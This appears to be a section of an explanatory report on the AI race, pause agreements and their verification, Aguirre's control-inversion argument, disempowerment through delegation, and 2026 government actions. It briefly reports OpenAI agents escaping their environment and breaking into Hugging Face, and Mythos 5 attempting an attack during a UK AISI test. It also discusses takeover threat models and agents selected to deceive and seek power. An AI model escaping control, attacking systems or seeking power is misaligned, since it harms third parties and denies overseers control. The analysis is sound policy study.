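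That view is convenient for the companies, since it excuses each of them from stopping. It is also slightly too strong, because a company can pause some of its work without waiting for its rivals. In August, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pause was only partial, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

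### Technologies that people have held back

Competition doesn't always defeat restraint. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many weapons that states thought useful but didn't build. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

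Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that nobody built. Governments dropped some of these projects because they seemed too expensive or unlikely to work, so those cases are weak evidence of restraint. In others, fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have mattered.

People have also held back civilian technologies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering could bring $1–10 trillion a year in benefits and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even the research. In the United States, safety rules have made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build.

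AI differs from these cases in ways that make restraint harder. AI companies expect to collect a lot of the value they create, whereas no single company could collect most of the benefits of cooling the planet. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, but AI companies can sell each model on the way to AGI.

Partial restraint may also not be enough. Limiting the number of nuclear power plants limits their waste, because two plants produce about twice as much as one. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban on such systems would fail even if it worked as well as the limits on nuclear weapons, since nine states now have those weapons.

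The most important restraint would have to come from the leading powers, and Aguirre concedes that the record of preventing major powers from developing something they strongly want "isn't great". In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An agreement to freeze AI at its current level would lock in the lead of whichever country was ahead.

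These cases show that restraint is sometimes possible despite competition, but they don't show that the United States and China could restrain each other over AGI. That would depend on whether each could check what the other was doing.

### How long a pause could last

A country can safely pause if it would discover cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress by picking up ideas from the leader. As the gap closes, it has fewer ideas left to pick up, so if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

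Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, however, so the longer it lasts, the faster a follower that cheats could catch up. After a 24-month pause, catching up would take only 5.7 months. A shorter catch-up time leaves less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, and from then on the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

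| Conditions | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China, includes a five-year pause. Even if monitoring cost half as much, cooperation in Gan's example would last only a little over two and a half years.

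Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of what either country can do, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. More generally, a pause in the model gets harder to sustain if computing power keeps growing. An agreement that also limited new data centres would address that growth directly. But even when cooperation is possible in the model, it isn't guaranteed, because both countries still race if each expects the other to.

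*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the monitoring an agreement would need. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors from rival states would check compliance. This monitoring is feasible now because a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power.

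Better training methods could make such limits useless. Estimates suggest these methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, ten chips would be enough in a little over eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster rate. Barnett therefore thinks a lasting pause would also need restrictions on some AI research, which are harder to verify than limits on chips.

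It would also have to start before anyone had trained a dangerous model. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may run on just a few, and its files can fit on an ordinary hard drive. A country that deleted such a model couldn't prove that it hadn't kept a copy.

### Whether advanced AI gives its owner power

The competition argument assumes that whoever builds AGI gets to use its power. Aguirre denies this for the most advanced systems, which he thinks would absorb power instead of granting it. His argument is roughly:

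1. A tool gives its owner power because the owner decides what it does.
2. As AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it makes more of the decisions itself, and its owner is less able to understand or override them.
3. Past some point, the power belongs to the AI and not to its owner.
4. So whoever wins a race to superintelligence won't keep control of it for long, if at all.

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre concludes that the race is self-defeating, because the winner would only determine "who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world".

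If the competitors believed this, their choice would change. Suppose a company that races alone gets 2 instead of 4 in the earlier table. A company that expects its rival to pause then does better by pausing too, since it gets 3 rather than 2. But if it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing, so the two would need some way to reassure each other that they will pause. Aguirre compares this to the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers realised that even an unanswered nuclear attack would ruin the attacker, and agreed to reduce their arsenals.

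The argument depends on superintelligence being uncontrollable, which nobody has proved. It is weaker for AGI, because Aguirre accepts that there is a case that people could manage systems that only match human experts. A system's owner also might not need control for long. For example, a general who expected to control a system for six months might think that was enough to win a war.

The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, raises a further difficulty, which is that people don't necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it. An AI that made a fortune on the stock market would have power, but people could still run their governments and their own lives. Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power to AI:

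- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or form friendships.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation.

Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to have extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. So Aguirre gives competitors good reason to doubt they could keep what they won, but he doesn't show that humanity as a whole would lose its power.

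### Losing influence by delegating work

People might also lose influence without any machine seizing it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) predicts that people will delegate as much work as possible to AI, including high-level decisions, because AI will be cheaper and more reliable. It also predicts that companies and governments will choose the agents that best help them beat their rivals, and that these agents will tend to deceive and seek power.

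Delegating decisions to AI could reduce people's influence even if every system were honest. A chief executive whose competitors let AI make their decisions has to do the same or fall behind. Aguirre asks at what point, after the AI's advice has been good again and again, the human's job shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead".

AI laboratories have already delegated much of their coding to AI. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's software, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). If those engineers spend the same number of hours checking code as they used to, each line gets about an eighth of the checking time, which may weaken the company's control of its own systems.

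It also speeds up research, though by less than one might expect from the figures. If programming takes half the time in a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Writing most of the code is also different from choosing what to build. But the more of the work AI does, the less the pace depends on how many researchers a company can hire.

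A serious objection is that people can delegate work without giving up authority. Shareholders don't run their companies, but they can replace the directors. Pensioners no longer work, but they vote and own property. Societies also limit what competition can do. A factory that employed children might undercut its rivals, so many countries forbid all factories to employ them. Similarly, a law could require a person to decide who goes to prison, however good a machine's judgement was.

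The prediction about selfish agents has a similar weakness, because it depends on what people select for. Farmers bred dogs that obey them, and customers may likewise prefer obedient AI. But their preference would select for obedience only if they could tell it from a convincing imitation.

The objection shows that people can delegate work and keep their influence, as long as they can still make and enforce the rules. Making and enforcing them may get harder as delegation spreads. A government that no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes would have less reason to listen to them, and competing countries may be reluctant to limit their own companies. Whether people lose influence this way therefore depends on how well society controls the operators.

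### What governments did in 2026

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for binding regulation under which the release of AI models that fail high safety standards would be "blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 10 June 2026). Two days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers (Fortune, 2026).

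Through the withdrawal, a government quickly controlled an operator, even one valued at almost $1 trillion, but nobody gained better control of the models themselves. Mythos 5 attempted an attack during a UK AISI test later in July. The withdrawal also did little to control the pace of research, because it restricted the use of two finished models but didn't stop laboratories from training new ones.

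A government can control AI companies without the public having control. In early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about how it tests models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Voters can't easily judge whether officials are using their power well if they don't know the testing criteria.

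On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

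The safety teams and internal standards could improve the companies' control of their systems, and the auditors could help society control the companies. How much the auditors help will depend on what they may inspect and what happens if they find a problem. Since the commitments are voluntary, a company may be able to abandon them just when they become expensive. The deadlines don't limit how fast the companies develop new models.

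On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, which relates to controlling individual systems. It would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, which relate to controlling operators.

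Burnham's warning about self-improvement is partly about pace, but the compact's announced topics don't include a limit on the speed of research. No country has yet agreed to the compact, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).
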